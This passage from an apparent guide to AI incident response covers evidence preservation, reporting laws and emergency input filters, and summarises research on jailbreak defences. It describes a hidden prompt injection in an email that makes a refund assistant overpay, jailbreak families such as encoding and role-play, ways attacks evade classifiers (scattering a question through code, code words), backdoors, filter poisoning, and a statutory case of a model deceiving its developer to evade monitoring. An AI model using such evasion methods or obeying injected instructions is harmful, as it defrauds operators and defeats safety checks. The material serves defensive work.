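5. Copy the documents that the model retrieved, in the form it received them, and the state of the index that selected them.
6. Save each tool call with its inputs and results, along with the matching records from payment systems, databases and web servers.
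7. Write down each containment action, who took it and when. For every copy, keep a checksum (a short code that reveals later changes) and a list of the people who handled it.

CoSAI recommends keeping nearly all of these items. The shop would need them to trace the courier's email that contained the hidden refund instruction. If staff delete the email without saving a copy, they lose the exact wording and can't search other messages for it. The tool records would show which refunds to reverse, and the index would show whether the assistant can still access a copy of the email.

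### Why replaying the prompt may fail

Even with the prompt saved, investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure, both because the model's answers vary and because containment can remove a condition the failure needed. Suppose an assistant overpays in one run out of five when a planted note is in its memory, and never otherwise. With the note in place, investigators who ran 20 replays would have only about a 1% chance of missing the fault. If containment included a memory reset, the fault would not appear even in a thousand replays, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that they had repaired the model.

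The same thing can happen if an emergency filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the model, the courier has edited a web page that the assistant read, or the provider has updated the model under the same name. Investigators should therefore rebuild the saved state in an isolated copy of the system, with the old filters and recorded tool results. Isolation also prevents a successful replay from sending a real refund.

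### Privacy limits on the record

Microsoft warns that privacy settings chosen to minimise stored data also leave investigators with fewer records. It advises reconciling privacy with investigators' needs before an incident and accepting compromises on both sides. Retention time is often the main problem. If an attack goes unnoticed for three weeks and the shop keeps prompts for seven days, the first two weeks of conversations are gone. CoSAI notes that storage limits can force similar deletions, and recommends setting retention goals when designing the system.

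A company might store times, model versions and tool calls for months, but full conversations for only a few days. When someone declares an incident, the company can suspend deletion for the affected accounts and let only the investigators see the data. If the conversations had already been deleted, the saved tool calls would still show which refunds were wrong, although investigators might never learn what led the assistant to issue them.

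OWASP also suggests storing fingerprints of malicious prompts to find variations across users. A cryptographic hash, the usual kind of fingerprint, finds only exact copies, because changing one letter produces a completely different hash. To catch reworded attacks, the company needs a method that compares meaning or shared phrases, and those fingerprints may reveal more about the original text.

### Blocking an attacker or watching for longer

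An attacker who loses access knows that someone has noticed, and may switch to another account or route. If staff watch before cutting off access, they may discover the attacker's other accounts and what the attacker wants. Brennen includes guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction" among the topics an incident policy should address, but does not recommend one over the other.

Whether to watch an attacker before blocking them depends on how much harm the delay allows and how likely it is to reveal something. Suppose an attack costs a shop $2,000 an hour, so watching for four hours would cost $8,000. If staff block the attacker at once, they may miss a second route that would cost $500 an hour for another week, or $84,000. If watching is sure to expose a second route, it is worth the $8,000 when the chance that one exists is above about 10%. If watching would expose it only half the time,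 that chance has to be above about 19%.

This calculation suits small, reversible losses. Staff shouldn't just watch while an attacker extracts customers' addresses or instructions for a weapon. If they do, the company has also knowingly let the harm continue, which may count against it in court, so Nelson and colleagues are right to advise consulting lawyers first.

Sometimes the shop can take a middle course by letting the conversation continue while the refund tool records each request without paying it. Staff would see what the attacker tries, at least until the attacker notices that no money has arrived. If the incident is a malfunction with no attacker, the case for watching is much weaker, because blocking can't alert anyone and staff can usually learn as much from an isolated copy of the system.

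### Reporting and corrective action by law

The following AI-specific rules matter most in December 2026. The deadlines are upper limits.

| Law | Covers | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies since 2 August 2026, with doubtful practical reach |
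| EU AI Act, Article 20 | High-risk systems that break the Act's rules | Corrective action immediately | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents with large developers' frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

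Under the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can therefore be the provider of that tool. High-risk uses include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, so the shop's refund assistant would probably not be high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have separate rules, and the Commission published an incident template for them in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

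The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This first report may be incomplete. The deadlines run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer's knowledge counts, and the deployer waits 12 days to tell the provider, the provider has only three of the 15 days left. Contracts should therefore require deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents at once.

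Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, but the provider doesn't have to wait for permission. The article doesn't specify whether an emergency restriction counts as part of an investigation. Blocking an account is unlikely to affect the analysis, but a memory reset or rollback might, so a provider would be wise to send a short notice first. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the incident report, and the law firm Latham & Watkins warns that reports often lead to further regulatory action.

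The Commission released its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission had not published the final version when the Act's 2026 amendments appeared.

Those amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties for such systems, but not Article 73. They also exempt high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a natural reading, few if any providers owe an Article 73 report in December 2026, but this isn't explicit in the text, so a provider with a serious incident needs legal advice.

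The amendments also change who receives some reports. Most go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The EU's AI Office instead receives reports about most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and about systems within very large online platforms or search engines. The Office can order companies it supervises to retain data.

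*Article 20* of the EU AI Act separately requires a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. A partial restriction might satisfy Article 20 if it brings the system back into compliance, but a filter that only reduces the number of violations probably wouldn't. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

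California's law covers far fewer companies. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The reporting duty falls on its developer, so the shop has none. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
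- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An ordinary jailbreak or a run of false refunds meets none of these definitions. Developers send the 15-day report to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the 24-hour report to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. Unlike Article 73, the law doesn't require developers to give notice before they alter the system. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish frameworks that explain how they respond to such incidents, and CalMatters (2025) reports that each violation of these frameworks can bring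 a fine of up to $1 million.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the terms announced then, large frontier developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Developers that operate in both states will have to plan for New York's shorter deadline in most cases.

For the shop, ordinary data-breach law matters more than any of these statutes. CoSAI points to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the breach laws of all 50 US states, and separate rules for finance, health care and critical infrastructure. If the assistant leaks European customers' addresses, the shop generally has 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the data protection authority, even if it doesn't yet know why the leak happened.

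## Building an emergency input filter

Staff can easily add or remove an input filter without changing the model, so it's often the first restriction they try. It works only if the harmful requests share a feature that software can recognise, and in the first hour staff may have only a few examples to identify it from.

Microsoft handles AI incidents in three stages. In the first hour, staff block the inputs they already know to be bad. Over the next 24 hours, they extend the block to related inputs. There can be thousands of these, so most of the blocking has to be automated. Then they fix the source, for example by updating a classifier or adjusting the model, which can take days or weeks. The first two stages give staff time to complete the third. Microsoft calls block lists "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. Microsoft also recommends giving each stage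 an owner, written conditions for starting and finishing it, and triggers for escalation.

### Matching known text

The simplest filter compares each message with a list of forbidden phrases. Suppose shoppers are pasting a paragraph from a forum into the online shop's assistant to get refunds they aren't owed. Staff can pick a distinctive phrase from the paragraph and block every message that contains it. In Microsoft's block-list service, a new entry usually takes effect within five minutes. An entry can have at most 128 characters, and a jailbreak may run to several pages, so staff need to choose the phrase carefully. They can check it by searching messages from before the attack. If ordinary customers were already using the phrase, it's too common.

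An exact-match filter misses any rewording, translation or misspelling. It also blocks people who quote the phrase for a good reason, such as a customer asking the shop whether the forum post is a scam.

A regular expression is a pattern that matches many similar strings at once, such as two words with up to 20 characters between them. Microsoft accepts regular expressions in its block lists for hosted OpenAI models. They still depend on surface wording, and their false matches add up. If staff write 1,000 patterns and each wrongly matches one legitimate message in 100,000, together they block about 1% of legitimate messages. Some badly written patterns also take a very long time to check against certain texts, so a rushed rule can slow down the whole service. Staff should time each new pattern on long messages before they switch it on.

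### Matching meaning

A similarity filter compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter measures how close a new message is to each known attack and blocks the message if any of them is close enough.

Microsoft offers a service of this kind for emerging incidents, which combines an embedding search with a small classifier. Han (2024), in *Announcing Custom Categories Public Preview in Azure AI Content Safety*, says it can be deployed for text in about an hour, starting from a definition and a few examples. That is a vendor's figure from the product's launch, and a team that also has to find and check the examples will probably need longer.

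Similarity filters catch many rewordings but often miss attacks written in code or disguised as a different kind of task, because the embedding reflects the disguise as well as the request. They also tend to match topic rather than intent. An honest question such as "How do I get a refund for a parcel that never came?" is close in meaning to a fraudulent version of the same request, so the filter may block customers the shop is meant to help.

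### Asking another model to judge

Staff can also write a policy describing what to block and have a second language model apply it to each message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that do this. The model receives the policy and the message, then returns a decision and its reasoning. Staff can change the policy without retraining the model, which is useful when they don't yet fully understand the incident. If a decision is wrong, they can read the reasoning and rewrite the policy sentence that caused it.

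The policy should describe both what to block and what to allow. For the refund fraud, it might block messages that try to change the assistant's rules, while allowing complaints, including angry ones, and questions about the fraud itself, which a vague policy will block.

The main drawbacks are computing use and delay. OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing on this kind of checking in some launches. To save time, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends the judge only the messages they flag. Sometimes the judge works in the background while the user sees the answer, and the system intervenes if it finds something unsafe. This works for text that does little harm in a few seconds, but it doesn't help if the model has already issued a refund.

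A judge's accuracy is also limited. OpenAI reports F1 scores of about 83% and 79–80% for its two models on two public tests of harmful text. F1 combines the share of harmful messages that a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. A filter with 80% for both would miss one harmful message in five, and one in five of its blocks would hit a harmless message. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. Because the judge is a language model, an attacker can also address instructions to it.

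### Training a classifier

A fine-tuned classifier learns to distinguish attacks from legitimate messages using labelled examples. It can pick up features that nobody thought to write into a policy, and it is usually much cheaper to run than a judge. However, staff need time to train it and enough examples to keep some unused for testing. Microsoft's trained filter needs at least 50 examples of the unwanted content and takes up to several hours to train, while Han gives a 24-hour limit for deployment.

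Running it can also be a bottleneck. Microsoft's documentation lists a limit of five checks a second and support only for English. A service with a million requests a day averages about 12 a second, so it would first need a filter that takes less compute to pick out the suspicious requests.

A classifier misses attacks unlike anything in its training examples. If every attack in those examples uses role-play and no legitimate message does, the classifier may learn to block any message that uses role-play.

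### What happens after a match

Blocking is only one possible response to a match, and often the wrong one for an uncertain match. Staff can choose among several:

- **Refuse.** This suits near-certain matches. The refusal shouldn't reveal which rule matched. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, a manual for gateway software, includes an option to return the category, severity and threshold, which helps engineers but would also help an attacker.
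- **Ask again.** The system asks the user to rephrase or explain. Honest customers often get through on the second try, but so can attackers, so the number of tries needs a limit.
- **Send to a human.** If the shop's filter flags 2% of 2,000 complaints an hour, clerks get 40 an hour. At five minutes each, that takes four clerks.
- **Reroute.** A fallback model or a scripted form handles the request, so a wrongly flagged customer still gets some service.

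Staff can also start by running a new rule in a mode that logs matches without acting on them, which Kong's software supports. Half an hour in this mode shows whom the rule would have blocked, but the attack continues in the meantime. If the rule looks for a precise phrase from a known attack, staff can search old messages instead and learn much the same thing without the wait.

Staff also need to decide what happens if the filter crashes or takes too long. Letting every request through would allow the attack to resume, and blocking every request amounts to an unplanned shutdown. In the refund fraud case, sending requests to clerks until the filter recovers would avoid both.

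### The Rapid Response experiment

All of these filters are limited early in an incident because a few observed attacks are little help in predicting the next ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could help by generating variants of the observed attacks. They assumed that a provider can recognise a harmful answer only after sending it, which is roughly the position of a provider that discovers a jailbreak in its logs.

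The experiment started with a successful attack. A language model summarised the attack's strategy and wrote similar attacks that asked for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts for each family of attack. Each defence learned from the original attack, these variants and a set of harmless messages. The researchers then tested each defence with new attacks of the same kind and with altered versions that it hadn't seen.

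The attacks fell into six families: automatic rewriting of a request, disguise as a harmless task, appeals to change the model's rules, very long prompts full of examples, gradual escalation over a conversation, and encoding. The defences protected three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, and the results below are averages over all three.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | A language model writes regular expressions and revises them if they match harmless messages | Cut attack success more than 15-fold after one example per family, but did much worse on unseen variants |
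| Embeddings | A simple classifier works on the numbers that represent each message | Also did much worse on unseen variants |
| Judge with examples | A guard model sees the five most similar known attacks before deciding | Lost less of its effect on unseen variants |
| Defensive text | Software adds a reminder to the user's message before the model reads it | Sometimes did better on unseen variants, but gained little from generated ones |
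| Fine-tuned guard | A guard model trains on the attacks, variants and harmless messages | Cut attack success by 99.6% on seen variants and 93.6% on unseen ones, after one example per family |

Most of the fine-tuned guard's improvement came from the generated variants. Using all of them cut the average attack success rate across the seen and unseen tests from 12% to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

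Some of the variants were faulty. In one, a dangerous request had become a question about building an emergency warning signal for a community. If staff label such a message as an attack, they train the filter to block harmless messages, so someone has to check at least a sample of the variants.

All five defences made the system refuse more legitimate messages. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned guard, and Peng and colleagues considered it acceptable for all five. But the test probably understates the problem, because the harmless messages came from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that its creators had already filtered for inappropriate content. It would have contained few of the borderline cases that an emergency filter is most likely to get wrong, such as a novelist writing about a crime. The guard had also been trained on messages from the same collection, which Peng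 and colleagues acknowledge partly explains its good result. A company should run the same test on its own customers' messages.

Even a 1.3% success rate is too high for some harms. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. Rapid response suits attacks that need sustained use of the model, or that people first try on minor requests, because the provider has a chance to react.

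### What later work adds

Peng and colleagues counted examples but didn't measure time, so they didn't establish whether a company could do all this within a day. Later researchers have tested that, along with how a company would notice a new attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective as attacks change.

Filters can block far fewer attacks when the attacks take an unfamiliar form. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 harmful requests in three ways. Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta, blocked 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those in a template, 20% of those inside computer code and 12% of the encoded ones.

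Yang and colleagues built a filter that flags messages unlike its training data and retrains on them. It caught 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and typically adapted to a new one in two training steps. They had prepared it with other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so the task was easier than detecting something wholly new.

The method fails when a harmful message looks ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on six threats that had got past a commercial filter from the Chinese security company Sangfor. On two of them, both misinformation written in plain language, the detector never reacted, so the filter never adapted. People found such gaps mainly through customer complaints, such as one from a bank that had noticed requests for help with gambling.

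Ming and colleagues also give the best evidence on speed. Their system, in use at Sangfor since April 2026, retrains the filter for each new threat:

1. Security staff confirm the threat, describe it and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training messages, half of them legitimate, in about five hours.
3. Software checks the labels and selects the most useful messages in about three hours.
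4. Training takes about six hours on eight high-end processors.

The total is 16 hours, or 24 when the filter needs a second round of training. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours of work per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language that the text-writing models handled poorly, and then handed it to people. So with preparation, a company can move a classifier update from Microsoft's third stage into the second.

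Legitimate users got much of the benefit from retraining. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of role-play attacks but also blocked 67% of the legitimate role-play messages in the test. After retraining, it caught 98% and wrongly blocked 1.7%. For gambling, the share of harmful messages caught rose from 43% to 99%, and wrongful blocks fell from 18% to 1.5%. The legitimate training messages on gambling, such as advice on how to stop, covered the same subject as the harmful ones, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart by topic alone.

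Ming and colleagues also found that training only on messages the old filter misclassified or classified with low confidence produced a worse filter than including some easy ones. This is a good reason to include easy messages even in an emergency, when teams may be tempted to train only on the failures.

These figures come from people who worked with or for Sangfor, and most of the test messages come from the company's own traffic. The filter did nearly as well on attacks reproduced from other researchers' work, which makes the results more convincing. But it handles only single requests or exchanges, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

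*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) examines a method that stores examples of safe behaviour and adds the most relevant few to the model's context when a request arrives. Staff could then respond to a new attack by adding examples to the store instead of retraining the model.

Attackers can influence any filter that learns from incoming attacks, and *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes practical attacks on the Rapid Response method. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat partly for this reason. In an incident, staff should likewise know where each training example came from and test every new version on messages not used in the update.

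### Text from documents and tools

The filters described so far check only what a user types, so they miss a prompt injection in a document or tool result, like the one in the courier's email.

Staff therefore need another check after the software has fetched the material and before the model reads it. CoSAI's sample procedure for prompt injection scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration, and responds differently to each:

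- If the text came from a user, the system suspends the session and a person reviews the conversation.
- If it came from a retrieved document, the system removes the content, ranks the document lower or validates it more strictly.
- If it came from the agent's configuration, staff take the agent offline for a security review.

Dropping one email from the context lets the customer carry on, and the assistant may lose only a delivery date. Refusing the whole request would punish a customer who did nothing wrong. The assistant should say that some information is unavailable, since otherwise it may guess what is missing.

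The check has to read the text in the form the model receives it. If the instruction in the courier's email is invisible on screen, neither a person looking at the email nor software that checks a picture of the page would detect it. Long inputs may also exceed what the check can read at once. The guard model that Peng and colleagues used can read 8,192 tokens at a time, roughly 6,000 English words, and they cut out the middle of anything longer. For documents, splitting the text into overlapping pieces and checking each one is safer.

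Documents also produce different false alarms. Real business emails are full of instructions, such as "please refund the customer", so a filter that blocks every command would leave the assistant with little to read. The judge's policy should be to flag text meant to direct the assistant itself, or to make it do something the customer didn't request. Even then, the judge may flag a security newsletter that quotes an attack.

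If the filter wrongly blocks a refund policy, it affects every conversation that needs that policy, whereas a wrongly blocked message affects only one customer. Staff should therefore test the filter on the most frequently used documents first and approve exceptions by hand. Each exception should apply to only one version of a document, so that a later edit triggers a new check.

Staff can also run the filter over everything the assistant could retrieve, to find hostile passages that no customer has triggered yet. Attackers can still evade these classifiers, as the EchoLeak email did. While the refund tool is still connected, one missed email can cost money, so for this incident the filter is better as a second layer than as the only restriction.

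### Incidents that an input filter can't contain

An input filter can block harmful requests only if they differ from normal ones and pass through the filter. In many incidents, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

| Incident | Why the filter fails | Better first measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to ordinary requests | The requests have nothing unusual in common | Output filter or fallback model |
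| Altered or poisoned model | Customers ask the same things as before | Return to a verified version |
| Stolen credentials | The thief's requests can look like the owner's | Revoke the credentials |
| Copying a model through many queries | Each query is harmless by itself | Cap on requests |
| Stolen weights | The thief runs the model elsewhere | None on the original service |

CoSAI gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when someone says "thanks". The fault is that a harmless word triggers an action, so staff should disconnect the curtain control rather than block the word.

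If the bad answers all concern one subject, staff can block that subject, as Microsoft did when it had the Bing chatbot refuse certain questions. Customers' ordinary questions on the subject will also go unanswered, but the rest of the service continues. CoSAI also lists backdoors, in which an attacker has altered a model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase. A filter can block the phrase if investigators find it, but they can rarely be sure that it's the only one, so there is reason to replace the model soon even with the filter in place.

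Before building a filter, staff can save hours by testing whether a person can tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. They can take 20 harmful cases and 20 ordinary ones, show a colleague only the requests, and ask the colleague to sort them. If the colleague does no better than chance, the requests probably contain no obvious signal, and staff should start with another restriction.

### A plan for the first 24 hours

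In this hypothetical incident, a company runs a public writing assistant that handles 10,000 requests an hour. At 9 a.m. it learns that people are using a jailbreak from a forum to write scam emails in the names of real banks. Staff have 12 examples. An input filter is a reasonable first choice because the assistant has no tools to disconnect, the harm grows with the number of emails, and the attackers keep opening new accounts. But the filter could also block legitimate requests, since banks use the assistant to write genuine notices and security trainers use it to write sample scams.

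| Hours | Work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Save the 12 conversations. Block distinctive phrases from them. | The block stops most of the known attacks and almost no older messages |
| 1–4 | Run a similarity filter without blocking. Label what it flags and write a policy for a judge. | The judge passes a test on messages that staff didn't use to write the policy |
| 4–18 | Let the judge block messages. Meanwhile, generate variants, check them and train a classifier. | The classifier is ready for testing |
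| 18–20 | Test the classifier on unused attacks, similar legitimate messages and ordinary traffic. | It catches more than the judge without more wrongful blocks |
| 20–24 | Run it beside the judge without blocking, then switch over. | The commander approves the handover to the team fixing the source |

In the first hour, staff find three phrases that recur in the attacks and search for them in a week of older traffic, about 1.7 million requests. One phrase appears 900 times, mostly in genuine bank notices, so staff drop it. The other two appear twice in total. A filter using those two phrases stops 11 of the 12 known attacks and is live by 9.45.

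The similarity filter then flags 3% of traffic, or 300 requests an hour. Two reviewers label 200 of these, finding 80 attacks and 120 legitimate messages. They write the policy using half of each group and test it on the rest. The judge catches 38 of 40 attacks and wrongly blocks 3 of 60 legitimate messages. If those rates hold, it will wrongly block about nine people an hour, and the company sends their requests to a reviewer instead of refusing them. The judge also checks a random 5% of the unflagged requests in the background, because the similarity filter will miss some attacks.

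Staff build the classifier on Sangfor's timetable. They confirm and describe the threat between hours 2 and 4, while they label messages. They set aside the 40 test attacks and use the other 52 as models for the variants. Sangfor requires at least 30. Half of the generated messages are legitimate messages on the same subject, including realistic bank notices, training material and questions from people who have received a scam.

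A company without a training system ready should skip the classifier on the first day and keep improving the judge's policy. If the number of scam emails hasn't clearly fallen by hour 4, the commander should stop waiting for a better filter. The company can turn off email writing for everyone outside an allowlist of banks and trainers, or take the assistant offline if the emails continue under other names.

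## Setting the filter's threshold and counting its cost

A classifier scores each message for how suspicious it is, say from 0 to 1, and staff choose the threshold at which the filter starts to block. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 stops more attacks, but it also blocks every legitimate message that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The filter's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it blocks.

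A low threshold also gives some protection against disguised requests. If a request for a scam email scores 0.9 and a reworded version scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 stops both, while a threshold of 0.7 misses the reworded one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak then gives an attacker access to material in this margin but not to the seriously harmful material.

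### A million requests a day

Attacks are usually rare, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, blocks 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests, so 1.9% of the requests it blocks are attacks. If the false-positive rate were 0.05%, the filter would block about 500 legitimate requests, and 16% of the requests it blocked would be attacks.

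Lowering the rate from 0.5% to 0.05% while still catching 95% of attacks requires a better classifier, because raising the threshold alone makes the filter miss more attacks. The table shows one classifier at three thresholds, with invented catch rates of 80%, 95% and 99%.

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 | 14% |
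| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Staff should set the threshold by comparing the cost of stopping each additional attack with the harm that attack would do. A small share of correct blocks isn't by itself a reason to raise the threshold. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 15 more attacks and blocks 4,500 more legitimate requests, or 300 per additional attack stopped. Moving from the middle to the low one blocks 11,250 more per additional attack stopped. If each wrongful block costs $2 in lost sales and support, stopping an additional attack costs $600 in the first move and $22,500 in the second. The middle threshold is therefore best if an attack does $5,000 of harm, and the low one is best if it does $100,000.

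Staff need large tests to tell these rates apart. If a filter blocks none of 1,000 harmless test messages, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 people a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, staff need to test about 6,000 harmless messages without a block.

Missed attacks are even harder to count. At the middle threshold, the filter lets through about 995,000 requests a day, five of which are attacks, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of including one. Staff have to estimate the catch rate from known attacks, which may be easier to catch than unnoticed ones.

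### Why an emergency can justify a lower threshold

During an incident, attacks may be much more common. Suppose a jailbreak spreads on a forum and harmful requests rise from 100 a day to 10,000. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one then stops 400 more attacks, with about 111 wrongful blocks for each. Those blocks cost about $220 per additional attack stopped, down from $22,500, so the low threshold is best even if an attack does only $5,000 of harm. When the attackers give up, the cost per attack stopped rises again, and staff should raise the threshold.

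The alternative to a strict filter may be full shutdown, which would turn away all legitimate users instead of 5% of them. Customers may tolerate wrongful refusals for a day but leave if they continue for a month.

Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although it wasn't responding to an incident. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and its classifier couldn't yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole launch by weeks or months. With the broad block in place, people who didn't need the model for biology could use it in the meantime.

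### Constitutional Classifiers, January 2025

The main public evidence on what such filters can achieve comes from Anthropic researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample requests and answers for each subject, and software then translated them, reworded them and rewrote them as jailbreak attempts. One classifier checks the request, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

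To set the two thresholds, the researchers first fixed limits on wrongful blocks. For instance, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer conversations. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. An emergency team can use the same method with looser limits.

The researchers offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all such questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

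That rate is far too high for normal service, but it could be acceptable for a few hours if the alternative is shutdown. Shutdown costs the online shop $20,000 an hour, so turning away 44% of customers might cost about $8,800 an hour. Under the earlier break-even formula, the filter would have to stop 78% of a $50,000 hourly harm to be cheaper than shutdown.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much less intrusive. It cut the success rate of 10,000 generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary with later results, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

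Anthropic then let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was good enough, which real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas staff in an incident could update theirs. Even so, a filter that holds for five days would need updates to cover an investigation of several weeks.

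### Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in checking requests and answers separately. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long, harmless-looking text, such as a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble them. The input classifier finds no harmful question because the model has not yet put it together. An attacker can also have the model use code words in its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looks like a recipe to the output classifier.

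The newer design uses an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request. For example, text about food flavourings has a very different meaning if the request defined them as chemicals. The classifier checks the request first, then checks the growing answer in batches.

Judging both together with the same large classifier takes 50% more computing than using the older pair, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less computing. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide whether to block.

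Using two stages helps with the base-rate problem as well as the cost. Suppose the probe passes 55,000 of the million requests to the second classifier, including 98 of the 100 attacks. Attacks then make up 0.18% of the requests the second classifier receives, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests it receives, it blocks about 550, or 0.055% of all legitimate traffic. However, 1% is harder to achieve here than on ordinary traffic, because these requests already look suspicious.

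Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They count a jailbreak as serious if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks (older design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
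| Joint check | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Joint check in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

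Testers found two jailbreaks for the joint check, which is weak evidence of improvement on its own because they would have found only about four at the older system's rate. The three newer systems together give stronger evidence, with eight jailbreaks where the older rate would have produced about 19. Judging requests and answers together may not account for the whole difference, because the bounty rules, some of the questions and the underlying classifiers also changed between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

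Anthropic's description of the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38% overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was a rise in refusals in a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all requests that the new system flagged during a month of real traffic. In the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073%, so the reduction is about a third. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate can't be much above it and may be lower.

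### Relying on an input filter alone

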